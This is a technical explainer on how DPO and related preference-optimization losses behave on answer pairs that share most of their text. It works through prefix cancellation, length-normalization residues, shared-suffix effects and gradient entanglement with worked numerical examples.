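# Training on preference pairs that share most of their text

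## How a model learns from a pair of answers

Preference optimization trains a language model on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two answers, one marked preferred and the other dispreferred. Training reduces a number called the loss, which falls as the model gives the preferred answer more probability relative to the dispreferred one. Developers usually apply the method once a model can already write fluently and follow instructions, to make its answers more helpful or to stop it from complying with harmful requests.

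The two answers in a pair may be quite different texts, or one may be a near-copy of the other. Near-copies look ideal for training because they differ only in the part that matters. But with such pairs, part of the training signal cancels, part of it works against the preferred answer, and that answer can become less likely even as the loss improves. These effects result from how a model assigns probability to a whole answer and which quantities the loss depends on.

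### The probability of an answer

A language model processes text in chunks called tokens. A token is often a whole short word and sometimes a piece of a longer one. Given the tokens so far, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To generate an answer, a program picks a token using these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

The same computation can score an answer that already exists. One runs the model over the prompt and the answer, reads off the probability of each actual token at its place, and multiplies. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, write the probability of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ as

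$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{k=1}^{|y|}\pi_\theta(y_k\mid x,\,y_{<k}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), $y_k$ is the $k$-th token of the answer and $y_{<k}$ are the tokens before it. Such products become tiny very quickly, so practitioners take logarithms, and the product becomes a sum:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_{k=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y_k\mid x,\,y_{<k}).$$

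A log-probability is never above zero. With natural logarithms, a token of probability 0.5 contributes about −0.69. Nine such tokens give an answer a log-probability of −6.2, or a probability of roughly 0.002, and two hundred give −139. A difference between two log-probabilities corresponds to a ratio of probabilities, so an answer whose log-probability falls by 5 becomes about 148 times less likely. In a long answer, that fall can be hard to notice in individual tokens. Spread evenly over two hundred tokens, it lowers each token's probability by about 2.5%, compared with over 40% in a nine-token answer.

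Each term in the sum depends on the prompt and the answer's earlier tokens, so the same word can contribute different amounts in two answers if the tokens before it differ.

### From imitation to comparison

Supervised fine-tuning continues a model's next-token training on prompts with good answers, which raises the log-probability of each answer. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, explain that it is called supervised because every prompt comes with a correct response.

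Good answers are hard to write, but people can often tell which of two answers is better even if they couldn't write either. In an example Jurafsky and Martin give, adapted from a public dataset, the prompt asks whether garlic helps with colds. The chosen answer is "It can be helpful against colds, but may make you stink", and the rejected answer is that garlic should help because it might be one of the best natural antibiotics. The two answers share little wording.

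Before 2023, the usual way to learn from such comparisons had two stages. Developers first trained a reward model, a separate network that scores answers. They then used reinforcement learning to make the language model produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for changing too much from its starting version. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that training with one loss on the pairs can replace both stages. The method is called DPO, after the paper's title.

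Their derivation begins with the goal of the reinforcement-learning stage. The trained model should earn a high expected reward $r(x,y)$, minus $\beta$ times its divergence from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The reference model is a frozen copy, normally of the model as supervised fine-tuning left it, and the number $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from it. The model that meets this goal best has a known form:

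$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}.$$

In words, take the reference model's probability for each answer, multiply it by a factor that grows with the reward, and divide by $Z(x)$ so that everything sums to one. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, and even estimating it is expensive. But the equation also runs backwards, and gives the reward in terms of the model:

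$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

In the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons, the probability that a person prefers one answer to another is $\sigma$ of the first answer's reward minus the second's. Here $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Both answers belong to the same prompt, so the term $\beta\log Z(x)$ appears in both rewards and cancels, leaving only probabilities that can be computed.

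### The loss and its gradient

Write $y_w$ for the preferred answer and $y_l$ for the dispreferred one (winner and loser). For either answer $y$, let $\Delta(y)$ be its log-probability under the model in training minus its log-probability under the reference model:

$$\Delta(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

The margin is the preferred answer's log-probability minus the dispreferred answer's, which DPO measures relative to the reference model:

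$$M=\Delta(y_w)-\Delta(y_l).$$

The DPO loss for one pair is then

$$\ell_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma(\beta M),$$

and the loss for a dataset is the average over its pairs. When training starts from the reference model itself, the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.693, whatever the answers are.

Training moves the parameters a small step against the gradient of the loss, which for one pair is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\;\sigma(-\beta M)\;\big[\nabla_\theta\Delta(y_w)-\nabla_\theta\Delta(y_l)\big].$$

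The bracket fixes the direction of the step. One term pulls the preferred answer up and the other pushes the dispreferred answer down, with equal weight. The reference model adds nothing to the bracket, because its log-probabilities do not change during training and so have a gradient of zero; it affects the step only through the factor in front. (Anyone checking the algebra should use the main text of the DPO paper. The derivation in its appendix swaps the two answers inside the sigmoid, which would give the largest updates to the pairs the model already orders best. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of a course on post-training, works through the steps with the correct sign.)

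The factor $\sigma(-\beta M)$ controls how strongly each pair affects the model's update. It equals one half at a margin of 0, approaches 1 if the model ranks the pair the wrong way round, and shrinks once the model separates the pair well. With $\beta=0.1$, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, it is 0.27 at a margin of 10 and 0.007 at a margin of 50. It never reaches zero, so each pair keeps affecting the model, though more and more weakly. When Rafailov and colleagues trained a summarizer on a naive variant without this factor, its summaries broke down into the word "when" repeated dozens of times.

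Because $\beta$ multiplies the margin inside the sigmoid, it also affects how quickly the push from a pair weakens as the margin grows. At $\beta=0.5$, the value in the paper's summarization experiments, the sigmoid factor is already down to 0.007 at a margin of 10. With a larger $\beta$, the push starts stronger but fades at a smaller margin. This fits Lambert's rule of thumb that a large $\beta$ keeps the model near the reference and a small one lets it move further away.

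### Only the margin counts

The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-probabilities. Suppose $\beta=0.1$, both answers start at a log-probability of −40, and training ends in one of the following ways.

| Preferred answer | Dispreferred answer | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| rises by 15, to −25 | rises by 5, to −35 | 10 | 0.313 |
| rises by 5, to −35 | falls by 5, to −45 | 10 | 0.313 |
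| falls by 5, to −45 | falls by 15, to −55 | 10 | 0.313 |

Most people who collect a preference pair have the outcome in the middle row in mind. In the bottom row, the preferred answer has become 148 times less likely than before training, an outcome that is common in real runs, but the loss is exactly the same as in the middle row. The factor $\sigma(-\beta M)$ is also the same, so the loss doesn't push any harder to raise the preferred answer's probability.

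The reference model is meant to keep the trained model from drifting, but it does not hold either answer near its old probability. It supplies only two constants to the loss, one for each answer, which shift the point from which the margin is measured. The loss lost track of the answers' absolute probabilities when $Z(x)$ canceled, the step that made DPO practical. Comparisons among all possible answers to a prompt would determine every probability, because probabilities must sum to one. A single pair fixes only one difference, which leaves the combined probability of the two answers undetermined.

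This also applies to several of DPO's competitors, which fit a general loss that Razin and colleagues write as any suitable function of the gap between the two log-probabilities. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, call the problem under-specification, because such losses specify how far apart the two log-probabilities should be but not what each should be.

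### A pair that differs in one word

The same paper contains a pair small enough to follow token by token. Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, an early and very modest language model, to name the mood of short tweets such as "1 week to my Birthday!" In one version of the task the preferred answer is "It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement", and the dispreferred answer is the same sentence with "negative". (They print the last word as "judgment" in the second answer, presumably by a slip, since their analysis needs the two endings to match.)

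| | Shared prefix | First difference | Shared suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | It has a | positive | sentiment based on my judgement |
| Dispreferred | It has a | negative | sentiment based on my judgement |

If each word counts as one token, each answer has nine tokens. The shared prefix consists of the tokens before the first difference, here "It has a". Each of these tokens has the same context in both answers. The shared suffix consists of the identical tokens after the first difference, here the five from "sentiment" to "judgement". Their contexts differ because the model predicts "sentiment" after "positive" in one answer and after "negative" in the other, and that earlier word stays in the context of every later token.

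Edit distance is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one answer into the other. For this pair it is 1. If the dispreferred answer were "a very negative sentiment", it would be 2 (one insertion and one substitution). Edit distance ignores position. Two answers that differ only in their last word also have an edit distance of 1, but they have no shared suffix, and training affects them differently.

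Pairs like this occur in real data. A ten-step solution to a mathematics problem that goes wrong at step seven shares its first six steps with a correct solution that begins the same way. Correcting a draft produces a pair as a by-product. The corrected text is the preferred answer, the draft is the dispreferred one, and most sentences appear in both. Two versions of a structured record, such as a form that a model fills in from a document, may differ by a single wrong label.

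The standard way of collecting preference data can also produce overlap. In the procedure that Rafailov and colleagues describe, both answers are samples from the same model for the same prompt, and a model with a strong tendency to answer in one way will often produce much the same answer twice. Razin and colleagues saw this when they built training data for refusing unsafe requests. They took two chat models that already refused most such requests, sampled two answers to each prompt, and had a judge model label each answer as a refusal or not. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, and a reward model chose which one to prefer. Two refusals can word the same message quite differently, so such a pair may have a large edit distance even though the two answers are nearly alike for the model.

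## Shared tokens before and after the first difference

The two answers in the sentiment pair, "It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement" and the same sentence with "negative", share eight of their nine words. The three shared words before the difference drop out of the DPO loss. The five after it remain, and Yuan and colleagues give conditions under which such words can lower the preferred answer's probability by more than the differing word raises it.

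### Why a shared prefix cancels

Let $p$ be the shared prefix, $a$ the rest of the preferred answer and $b$ the rest of the dispreferred one. An answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so it splits where the prefix ends:

$$\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)=\log\pi_\theta(p\mid x)+\log\pi_\theta(a\mid x,p),$$

$$\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)=\log\pi_\theta(p\mid x)+\log\pi_\theta(b\mid x,p).$$

The prefix term is the same number in both lines because each prefix token follows the same prompt and the same earlier tokens. Later tokens cannot affect it because these models use causal masking, which lets the computation at each token draw only on the text up to that point. *Accelerating Direct Preference Optimization with Prefix Sharing* (2024) uses this fact to save computing time. Typical DPO software runs the model over the prompt twice, once with each answer attached, but the prompt produces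 the same internal values both times, so the model only needs to process it once.

Subtracting one line from the other removes the prefix term. The reference model is a language model too, so its prefix terms cancel in the same way, and the margin becomes

$$M=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid x,p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x,p)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(b\mid x,p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b\mid x,p)}.$$

The prefix is absent from the margin, and therefore from the loss, its gradient and the factor $\sigma(-\beta M)$. This holds at every stage of training and for a prefix of any length. It is gradient cancellation, the exact disappearance of a token's contribution because both answers contain it in the same context. Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *TAB-PO*, a paper on training models to fill in structured records, state the requirement as "identical tokens under identical autoregressive prefixes". (Dropout,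 a technique that switches off random parts of the network during training, makes the two runs differ slightly, so the cancellation is exact only without it.)

The last formula is also the DPO margin of a different pair, one whose prompt is $x$ followed by $p$ and whose answers are $a$ and $b$. In symbols, with $pa$ for the prefix followed by $a$,

$$\ell_{\text{DPO}}(x;\;pa,\;pb)=\ell_{\text{DPO}}(xp;\;a,\;b).$$

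For the ten-step solution that goes wrong at step seven, DPO on the two full solutions is equivalent to DPO on steps seven onwards, with the problem and the first six steps as the prompt. Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Step-Controlled DPO*, write their loss with the shared steps in the prompt, and explain that this narrows training to the steps where errors are likely. But ordinary DPO on the same pairs would have given the same loss and gradient, so any benefit of such step-level training must come from the choice of pairs.

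Masking the shared prefix, which means setting its log-probabilities to zero before computing the loss, therefore cannot change DPO. Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Marco-o1 v2*. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on reasoning paths from search trees, where a correct and an incorrect path for the same problem begin alike, and they masked the common beginning to focus training on the parts that differ. The mask was the last of several changes, added when they were already using conservative DPO, which allows for some wrongly labeled pairs, together with an ordinary supervised fine-tuning term. Conservative DPO depends on the two answers only through the margin, so the prefix had already canceled there as well.

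With the mask, scores rose on four of seven benchmarks and fell on three. Accuracy rose from 48.6% to 51.0% on the MATH problems and from 8.6% to 12.6% on a block-stacking planning task. It fell from 10.0% to 8.0% on the harder AIME competition problems, a difference of about one question in sixty, and from 78.9% to 77.2% on English instruction-following. If the mask covered only the preference term, these differences are variation between runs. If it also covered the supervised term, where prefix tokens do affect training, it removed some ordinary next-token training, which would be a real change but a different one from what the paper describes.

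### Prefix probabilities can still move

Even when the shared prefix cancels out and the update comes entirely from the continuations, training can still change how well the model predicts the prefix, because the same parameters compute the probability of every token. Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026) make this point about their own method in *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*. The method gives very common tokens a weight of zero in the loss, so they stop contributing directly, but the parameters that compute their probabilities still change.

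A simplified model from Yuan and colleagues allows a rough estimate of the effect. Suppose that training changes only the network's last layer. At each position $i$, the earlier layers turn the context into a hidden state $h_i$, a long list of numbers. The last layer holds a vector of the same length for each vocabulary token. A token's score is the dot product of its vector with $h_i$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose too that the answers differ only in their last token, at position $L$. Then a DPO step of size $c$ adds $c\,h_L$ to the preferred token's vector, subtracts $c\,h_L$ from the dispreferred token's vector, and leaves all other tokens' vectors unchanged.

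Now look at an earlier position $i$, where the actual word is some third token. For a small step, its log-probability changes by

$$c\,(h_i\cdot h_L)\,\big(s_i[\text{dispreferred}]-s_i[\text{preferred}]\big),$$

where $s_i[\cdot]$ is the probability that the model gives each of the two differing tokens at that position. Raising the score of "positive" raises it wherever the hidden state resembles the one after "It has a". If "positive" was already the likelier candidate of the two at some earlier place, it takes probability from the word that actually stands there.

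The effect on a single token is usually small. Suppose "positive" has probability 0.03 and "negative" 0.01 at an early position, and $h_i\cdot h_L$ is half of $\lVert h_L\rVert^2$, the squared length of the final hidden state. The prefix token then loses $0.01\,c\,\lVert h_L\rVert^2$. If the model starts out undecided between the two candidates, the differing token gains $c\,\lVert h_L\rVert^2$, so a hundred such prefix tokens would offset the gain. Yuan and colleagues conclude that long prefixes make it more likely that both answers move in the same direction. That is reasonable as long as the small effects don't mostly cancel, which depends on the text. Because both answers share the prefix, a change in its probability affects them equally and leaves the margin unchanged.

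Fodeh and colleagues point out another drawback of cancellation. After supervised fine-tuning, a model may give a correct token, such as a field in a record, a probability of only 0.3. If both answers contain that field before their first difference, DPO provides no direct signal to raise its probability, which can stay low however long the model trains on the pair. To address this, they add a term to the loss that acts on such tokens separately.

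### Length normalization leaves a residue

Exact cancellation requires the loss to weight the two log-probabilities equally. Many current losses don't, because they divide each answer's log-probability by the answer's length. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) does this in a loss without a reference model, to stop training from favoring long answers. Without the division, the probability the trained model gave an answer rose much more strongly with the answer's length.

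Dividing by length also works with a reference model. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of openly released models, gives a DPO loss of this kind with $\beta=5$ for all three models whose preference training it tabulates. (That value is less extreme than it looks next to the usual 0.1. Divided by the length of a 50-token answer, it comes to 0.1 per token.) The quantity inside the sigmoid is now $\beta$ times

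$$\frac{\Delta(y_w)}{|y_w|}-\frac{\Delta(y_l)}{|y_l|}.$$

*Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* (2025) writes SimPO's loss out as a sum over tokens, which makes it plain that every token carries a weight of one divided by the length of its own answer. A shared-prefix token occurs once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so its net weight is

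$$\frac{1}{|y_w|}-\frac{1}{|y_l|}.$$

For a preferred answer of 50 tokens and a dispreferred answer of 80, each token in the shared prefix has a weight of $1/50-1/80=0.0075$, which is more than a third of the 0.02 for a token that occurs only in the preferred answer. If the answers share their first 40 tokens, the prefix has a total weight of 0.3 and the last ten tokens of the preferred answer have a total of 0.2, so more than half of the upward push goes to text that both answers contain.

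The sign depends on which answer is longer. If the 80-token answer is the preferred one, every prefix token has a weight of −0.0075, and training lowers the probability of the preferred answer's opening. This can happen with Fodeh and colleagues' method, which makes some dispreferred outputs by deleting a record from the correct one, leaving the preferred output longer. When the method's optional length normalization is on, the fields before the deleted record get a negative weight.

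With these losses, where the prompt ends also matters. Moving the 40 shared tokens into the prompt leaves answers of 10 and 40 tokens. The prefix weight becomes zero, while the weight of each remaining token rises from 0.02 to 0.1 in the preferred answer and from 0.0125 to 0.025 in the dispreferred one. Masking the prefix would therefore change the training, although it has no effect in plain DPO. When a pair differs by a one-for-one substitution, the two answers have equal lengths, so the residue is zero.

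SamPO also tries to remove the advantage of length, and it leaves a similar net weight on shared tokens for a different reason. It randomly samples the same number of tokens from each answer, equal to the length of the shorter one. If the answers have 50 and 80 tokens, it keeps every token of the shorter answer and each token of the longer one with probability 0.625. A shared-prefix token then has an average net weight of 0.375 if the shorter answer is preferred, compared with zero in plain DPO.

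### Why a shared suffix does not cancel

After the first difference, the answers may contain the same words again, but the model predicts them from different contexts. Even unrelated answers have many words in common. In a large public set of human comparisons between chatbot answers, Saini and colleagues found that 69 distinct tokens, mostly common ones, account for 85.9% of the tokens that the two answers in a pair share. A comma or a "the" that appears in both answers rarely has identical text before it, so little of this overlap cancels exactly.

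The shared suffix is the case where the contexts are still nearly the same. Yuan and colleagues analyze it in a theorem about two answers of equal length that differ in one token, with identical text on both sides of it. They reduce the model to its outputs. At each position, the only parameters are the vocabulary scores themselves. After one small DPO step, the theorem gives three results for the preferred answer:

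- tokens before the difference keep their probability;
- the token at the difference becomes more likely;
- every token after the difference becomes less likely, or at best stays the same.

The probabilities of the prefix tokens don't change because each position here has its own scores, so updates at other positions can't affect them through a shared last layer. The other two results follow from the softmax gradient alone. To raise the log-probability of a token with probability $s$, the gradient raises that token's score in proportion to $1-s$ and lowers every other token's score in proportion to that other token's own probability.

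**At the difference.** Both answers reach this position with the same context, so the same probabilities $s$ apply to both. In the preferred gradient minus the dispreferred one, the parts that involve $s$ cancel. What remains is +1 for the preferred token's score and −1 for the dispreferred token's score. In units of one step (so that the learning rate times $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta M)$ equals 1), the preferred token's log-probability changes by

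$$(1-s[\text{preferred}])\cdot 1+(-s[\text{dispreferred}])\cdot(-1)=1-s[\text{preferred}]+s[\text{dispreferred}].$$

This gain can never be negative. Yuan and colleagues reach the same expression in their appendix, but in the theorem in their main text the signs of the two probabilities are swapped. The two formulas agree when the probabilities are equal. When the model already orders a pair well, there is little left to gain at the deciding token, but the misprinted formula gives a large gain. For example, if the model gives the preferred token 0.9 and the dispreferred one 0.1, the true gain is 0.2, while the misprinted formula gives 1.8.

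**After the difference.** Let $t$ be a suffix token. Write $u$ for the model's probabilities at that position in the preferred answer, and $v$ for those in the dispreferred answer. Both answers contain $t$, so the preferred copy pulls its score up by $1-u[t]$ and the dispreferred copy pushes it down by $1-v[t]$. The net change in the score is $v[t]-u[t]$, and for any other token $k$ it is $v[k]-u[k]$. The log-probability of $t$ in the preferred answer therefore changes by

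$$(1-u[t])\,(v[t]-u[t])-\sum_{k\neq t}u[k]\,(v[k]-u[k]).$$

If the model gives $t$ a higher probability after the preferred word than after the dispreferred one, $v[t]-u[t]$ is negative. If every other token is at least as likely after the dispreferred word as after the preferred one, the sum is zero or positive, so subtracting it cannot raise the total, and the probability of $t$ falls. A token's gradient is larger where its probability is lower, and here the lower-probability copy of $t$ is the one after the dispreferred word, which training pushes down.

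### An example with a two-word vocabulary

Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens. At the difference each has probability 0.5, so the preferred one gains $1-0.5+0.5=1$. Let every suffix token have probability 0.9 in the preferred answer and 0.7 in the dispreferred one. The step lowers the score of the suffix token by 0.2 and raises the score of the alternative by 0.2. In the preferred answer, each suffix token changes by

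$$0.1\times(-0.2)-0.1\times 0.2=-0.04.$$

In the dispreferred answer, the same calculation with 0.3 in place of 0.1 gives −0.12. In the preferred answer, 25 suffix tokens together lose 1.0, which cancels the gain at the deciding word. With a 26th suffix token, the preferred answer as a whole becomes less likely.

If the confidences are reversed, with 0.7 in the preferred answer and 0.9 in the dispreferred one, the suffix becomes more likely in both. Each suffix token gains 0.12 in the preferred answer and 0.04 in the dispreferred one. The dispreferred answer loses 1 at the deciding word, but if the suffix is longer than 25 tokens, its gains there exceed that loss and both answers become more likely.

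| Suffix tokens | Preferred answer (0.9 against 0.7) | Dispreferred answer (0.9 against 0.7) | Preferred answer (0.7 against 0.9) | Dispreferred answer (0.7 against 0.9) | Margin, either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +0.8 | −1.6 | +1.6 | −0.8 | +2.4 |
| 25 | 0 | −4 | +4 | 0 | +4 |
| 50 | −1 | −7 | +7 | +1 | +6 |

The margin grows by the same amount in both cases, and it grows faster with a longer suffix. Anyone who watched only the loss would see rapid progress and couldn't tell whether the preferred answer was gaining or losing. (The table describes a single small step, after which all the probabilities are slightly different.)

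The gain at the deciding word also shrinks as the model learns it. Once the preferred token there has a probability of 0.9, the gain is only 0.2, and five suffix tokens with confidences of 0.9 and 0.7 in the two answers are enough to cancel it. The probability of a preferred answer may therefore rise early in training and fall later, if the gap in confidence over the suffix persists until then.

Edit distance is therefore a poor guide. Moving a one-word difference from the end of an answer to the start leaves the edit distance at 1 but turns the shared prefix into a shared suffix.

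### What the theorem takes for granted

The fall after the difference rests on two premises, one about confidence and one about parameters.

The premise about confidence is that, at each position in the suffix, the model gives the actual token a higher probability after the preferred word than after the dispreferred one, and gives every other possible token an equal or lower probability. Yuan and colleagues take this premise from an earlier analysis by Pal and colleagues. It is plausible after supervised fine-tuning on good answers, because the model was trained on the suffix following the right word. A mistake in a text can also make whatever follows harder to predict. But the suffix may be easier to predict after a familiar wrong name than after a rare correct one, and then the table's right-hand columns apply.

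The size of the gap in confidence between the two contexts matters as much as its direction. If the model is equally confident in both, the suffix terms cancel just as the prefix terms do. A trained model predicts the closing brackets and field names in a structured record almost perfectly, whatever label came before. If it gives each of these tokens a probability of 0.999 in the preferred context and 0.99 in the dispreferred one, each token loses 0.000018, and it would take more than 55,000 of them to offset a gain of 1. Yuan and colleagues say that the preferred answer's probability falls further as the suffix gets longer, which is true on their premises, but a short suffix of uncertain words can lower it more than pages of boilerplate.

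The premise about parameters is easier to miss. Yuan and colleagues introduce the probabilities in the two contexts as separate variables, and add that they are not independent because one model produces both. But their proof subtracts the two gradients within a single row of scores, as though both contexts shared that row. The theorem depends on this, because if each context had its own parameters, the dispreferred copy could not affect the preferred one, and the preferred suffix token would follow its own gradient upwards. In the two-word example, it would gain $0.1^2+0.1^2=0.02$ instead of losing 0.04 as in the theorem.

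Real networks lie between these extremes. Let $\rho$ be the fraction of an update made in one context that carries over to the other, with 0 for separate parameters and 1 for a single shared row. In the example, a preferred suffix token then changes by

$$0.02-0.06\,\rho,$$

which is negative only if $\rho$ is above one third. The closer the two confidences are, the more overlap it takes. At 0.9 and 0.85, the threshold is two thirds. Whether a shared suffix really pulls an answer down therefore depends on how similarly a given network treats the two contexts, and one can measure that by comparing gradients.

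### The experiment with GPT-2

Yuan and colleagues tested these ideas on GPT-2 small with the tweet-labeling task. They kept only the tweets labeled positive or negative in a public dataset. They used the true label in the preferred answer and the opposite label in the dispreferred one, and worded the answers in four ways.

| Format | Preferred answer for a positive tweet | Shared words before | Shared words after |
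|---|---|---|---|
| Single token | Positive. | 0 | 0 |
| Short suffix | Positive sentiment. | 0 | 1 |
| Long suffix | Positive sentiment based on my judgement. | 0 | 5 |
| Prefix and suffix | It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement. | 3 | 5 |

After supervised fine-tuning, they ran DPO and tracked the log-probabilities of both answers. The preferred answer became more likely only in the single-token format. It became less likely with the short suffix, and its probability fell further with the long suffix, which is the order the theorem predicts.

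They also compared the gradients' directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for gradients that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. In the single-token format, the similarity between the two answers' gradients soon dropped below zero and stayed there. It was positive with the short suffix and higher with the long one. For one pair in the prefix-and-suffix format, they compared the gradients token by token. The gradients for "positive" and "negative" had a similarity below zero, while the similarity for identical words was much higher, in some cases close to 1.

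High values on the suffix words support the premise about parameters, since they mean that an update in one context largely carries over to the other. Yuan and colleagues say that identical tokens in general tie the two answers together because their gradients are so similar, but this cannot be true of the prefix. "It has a" has the same context in both answers, so its gradients are identical, with a similarity of exactly 1, and they cancel and contribute nothing to the update. Similarity does harm only when the two gradients also differ in size, as they do for a suffix token that the model predicts less confidently in the dispreferred answer.

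The experiment does not test the premise about confidence, which may fail for some tweets in this dataset. "Positive" is the preferred word for cheerful tweets and the dispreferred word for gloomy ones. If GPT-2 gave "sentiment" a higher probability after "positive" than after "negative" regardless of the tweet, the premise would hold for the cheerful tweets and fail for the gloomy ones. With the numbers from the two-word example, preferred suffix tokens would then become more likely on average. For them to become less likely across the whole dataset, the model must give the suffix a higher probability when the label fits the tweet. Fine-tuning on correct labels could produce that, but the published curves do not show whether it did.

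Yuan and colleagues report a more serious difficulty themselves. Their general condition for the preferred answer to become more likely compares the size and direction of the two answers' gradients. Both the short-suffix and long-suffix formats met this condition, yet the preferred answers became less likely. They suggest that the condition describes one very small step and may be too loose an approximation. This may well be the reason, since a real run takes many steps and mixes the updates from many tweets, but it means that the measured gradients do not explain the fall.

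The four formats also don't separate the effect of a word's position from the effect of the answer's length. Each step from the single token to the long suffix adds words after the difference, so any process that made the extra words less likely would give the same ordering. A fifth format, such as "Based on my judgement, the sentiment is positive", would have put the shared words before the difference. The theorem predicts no fall in the preferred answer's likelihood for that format, so a fall would have pointed to some other cause.

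## When the two answers' probabilities move together

In the sentiment experiment, the preferred answers became less likely even though their gradients met Yuan and colleagues' condition for becoming more likely. That condition applies to every preference pair, including pairs with no text in common. Both probabilities depend on the same parameters, so a step that lowers the dispreferred answer's probability also changes the preferred answer's. The condition compares this side effect with the step's direct effect.

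### The effect of one step on each answer

Write $g_w$ for the gradient of the preferred answer's log-probability and $g_l$ for the gradient of the dispreferred answer's. Each is a long list of numbers, one per parameter. A DPO step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the parameters by

$$C\,(g_w-g_l),\qquad C=\eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta M).$$

For a small step, an answer's log-probability changes by the inner product (dot product) of its own gradient with the change in the parameters. This is a first-order approximation, because it ignores how the gradients themselves change along the way. It gives

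$$\text{change in }\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\approx C\,\big(\lVert g_w\rVert^2-g_w\cdot g_l\big),$$

$$\text{change in }\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\approx C\,\big(g_w\cdot g_l-\lVert g_l\rVert^2\big).$$

The squared norms of the two gradients, $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$ and $\lVert g_l\rVert^2$, give the direct effects, which raise the preferred answer's probability and lower the dispreferred answer's. The inner product $g_w\cdot g_l$ appears in both lines and gives the side effects. When it is positive, lowering the dispreferred answer's probability also lowers the preferred answer's, and raising the preferred answer's probability also raises the dispreferred answer's. Yuan and colleagues use the term "gradient entanglement" for this dependence of each answer's probability change on the other answer's gradient. The two probabilities move independently only when the inner product is zero.

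Subtracting the second line from the first gives the change in the margin,

$$C\,\big(\lVert g_w\rVert^2-2\,g_w\cdot g_l+\lVert g_l\rVert^2\big)=C\,\lVert g_w-g_l\rVert^2,$$

which is never negative. A small enough DPO step therefore always improves the loss on its own pair, and the two answers can move in one of three ways.

| Inner product | Preferred answer | Dispreferred answer |
|---|---|---|
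| below both squared norms | rises | falls |
| above the preferred answer's squared norm, below the dispreferred answer's | falls | falls further |
| above the dispreferred answer's squared norm, below the preferred answer's | rises further | rises |

A single small DPO step cannot both lower the preferred answer's probability and raise the dispreferred answer's. For that to happen, the inner product of the two answers' log-probability gradients would have to exceed both gradients' squared norms, but it can never exceed the larger one.

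Suppose the squared gradient norms are 4 for the preferred answer and 9 for the dispreferred one, the inner product is 5, and $C=1$. The preferred answer's log-probability changes by $4-5=-1$ and the dispreferred one's by $5-9=-4$, so the margin grows by 3 while both answers become less likely. If the squared norms are swapped, the changes are $+4$ and $+1$, and the margin again grows by 3. When the two log-probabilities move together, they rise if the preferred answer has the longer gradient and fall if the dispreferred one does.

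The same test can be written with the cosine similarity of the gradients, which here is $5/(2\times 3)=0.83$. The preferred answer's probability falls if the cosine is larger than $\lVert g_w\rVert/\lVert g_l\rVert$, which here is 0.67. If the two gradients had equal lengths, that ratio would be 1, which no cosine can exceed, so DPO would never move the two probabilities in the same direction. Similar gradients would only make it separate them more slowly. Yuan and colleagues often found that the dispreferred answer's gradient was longer, which makes a joint fall more likely than a joint rise.

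### How different losses weight the two answers

DPO multiplies both gradients by the same factor. Other losses use different factors, $d_w$ for the preferred answer and $d_l$ for the dispreferred one, and the changes become

$$\eta\,\big(d_w\lVert g_w\rVert^2-d_l\;g_w\cdot g_l\big)\quad\text{and}\quad \eta\,\big(d_w\;g_w\cdot g_l-d_l\lVert g_l\rVert^2\big).$$

With positive weights, the preferred answer therefore rises when

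$$g_w\cdot g_l<\frac{d_w}{d_l}\,\lVert g_w\rVert^2,$$

and the dispreferred answer falls when

$$g_w\cdot g_l<\frac{d_l}{d_w}\,\lVert g_l\rVert^2.$$

Raising the ratio $d_w/d_l$ makes the first condition easier to meet and the second one harder. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines the two conditions into a band. When the inner product is positive, the answers separate if the ratio lies between $g_w\cdot g_l/\lVert g_w\rVert^2$ and $\lVert g_l\rVert^2/(g_w\cdot g_l)$. In the example, the band runs from 1.25 to 1.8, so DPO's ratio of 1 is too low.

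The next table shows several losses applied to this pair. The weight on the dispreferred answer is 1 in every row, so you can compare signs between rows but not step sizes.

| Loss and setting | $d_w/d_l$ | Preferred | Dispreferred | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO, preferred answer 80 tokens, dispreferred 50 | 0.625 | −2.5 | −5.9 | +3.4 |
| DPO | 1 | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| SPPO, target 1,000, both log-probabilities −40 | 1.08 | −0.7 | −3.6 | +2.9 |
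| SimPO, preferred answer 50 tokens, dispreferred 80 | 1.6 | +1.4 | −1 | +2.4 |
| SLiC-HF with likelihood weight 1 | 2 | +3 | +1 | +2 |
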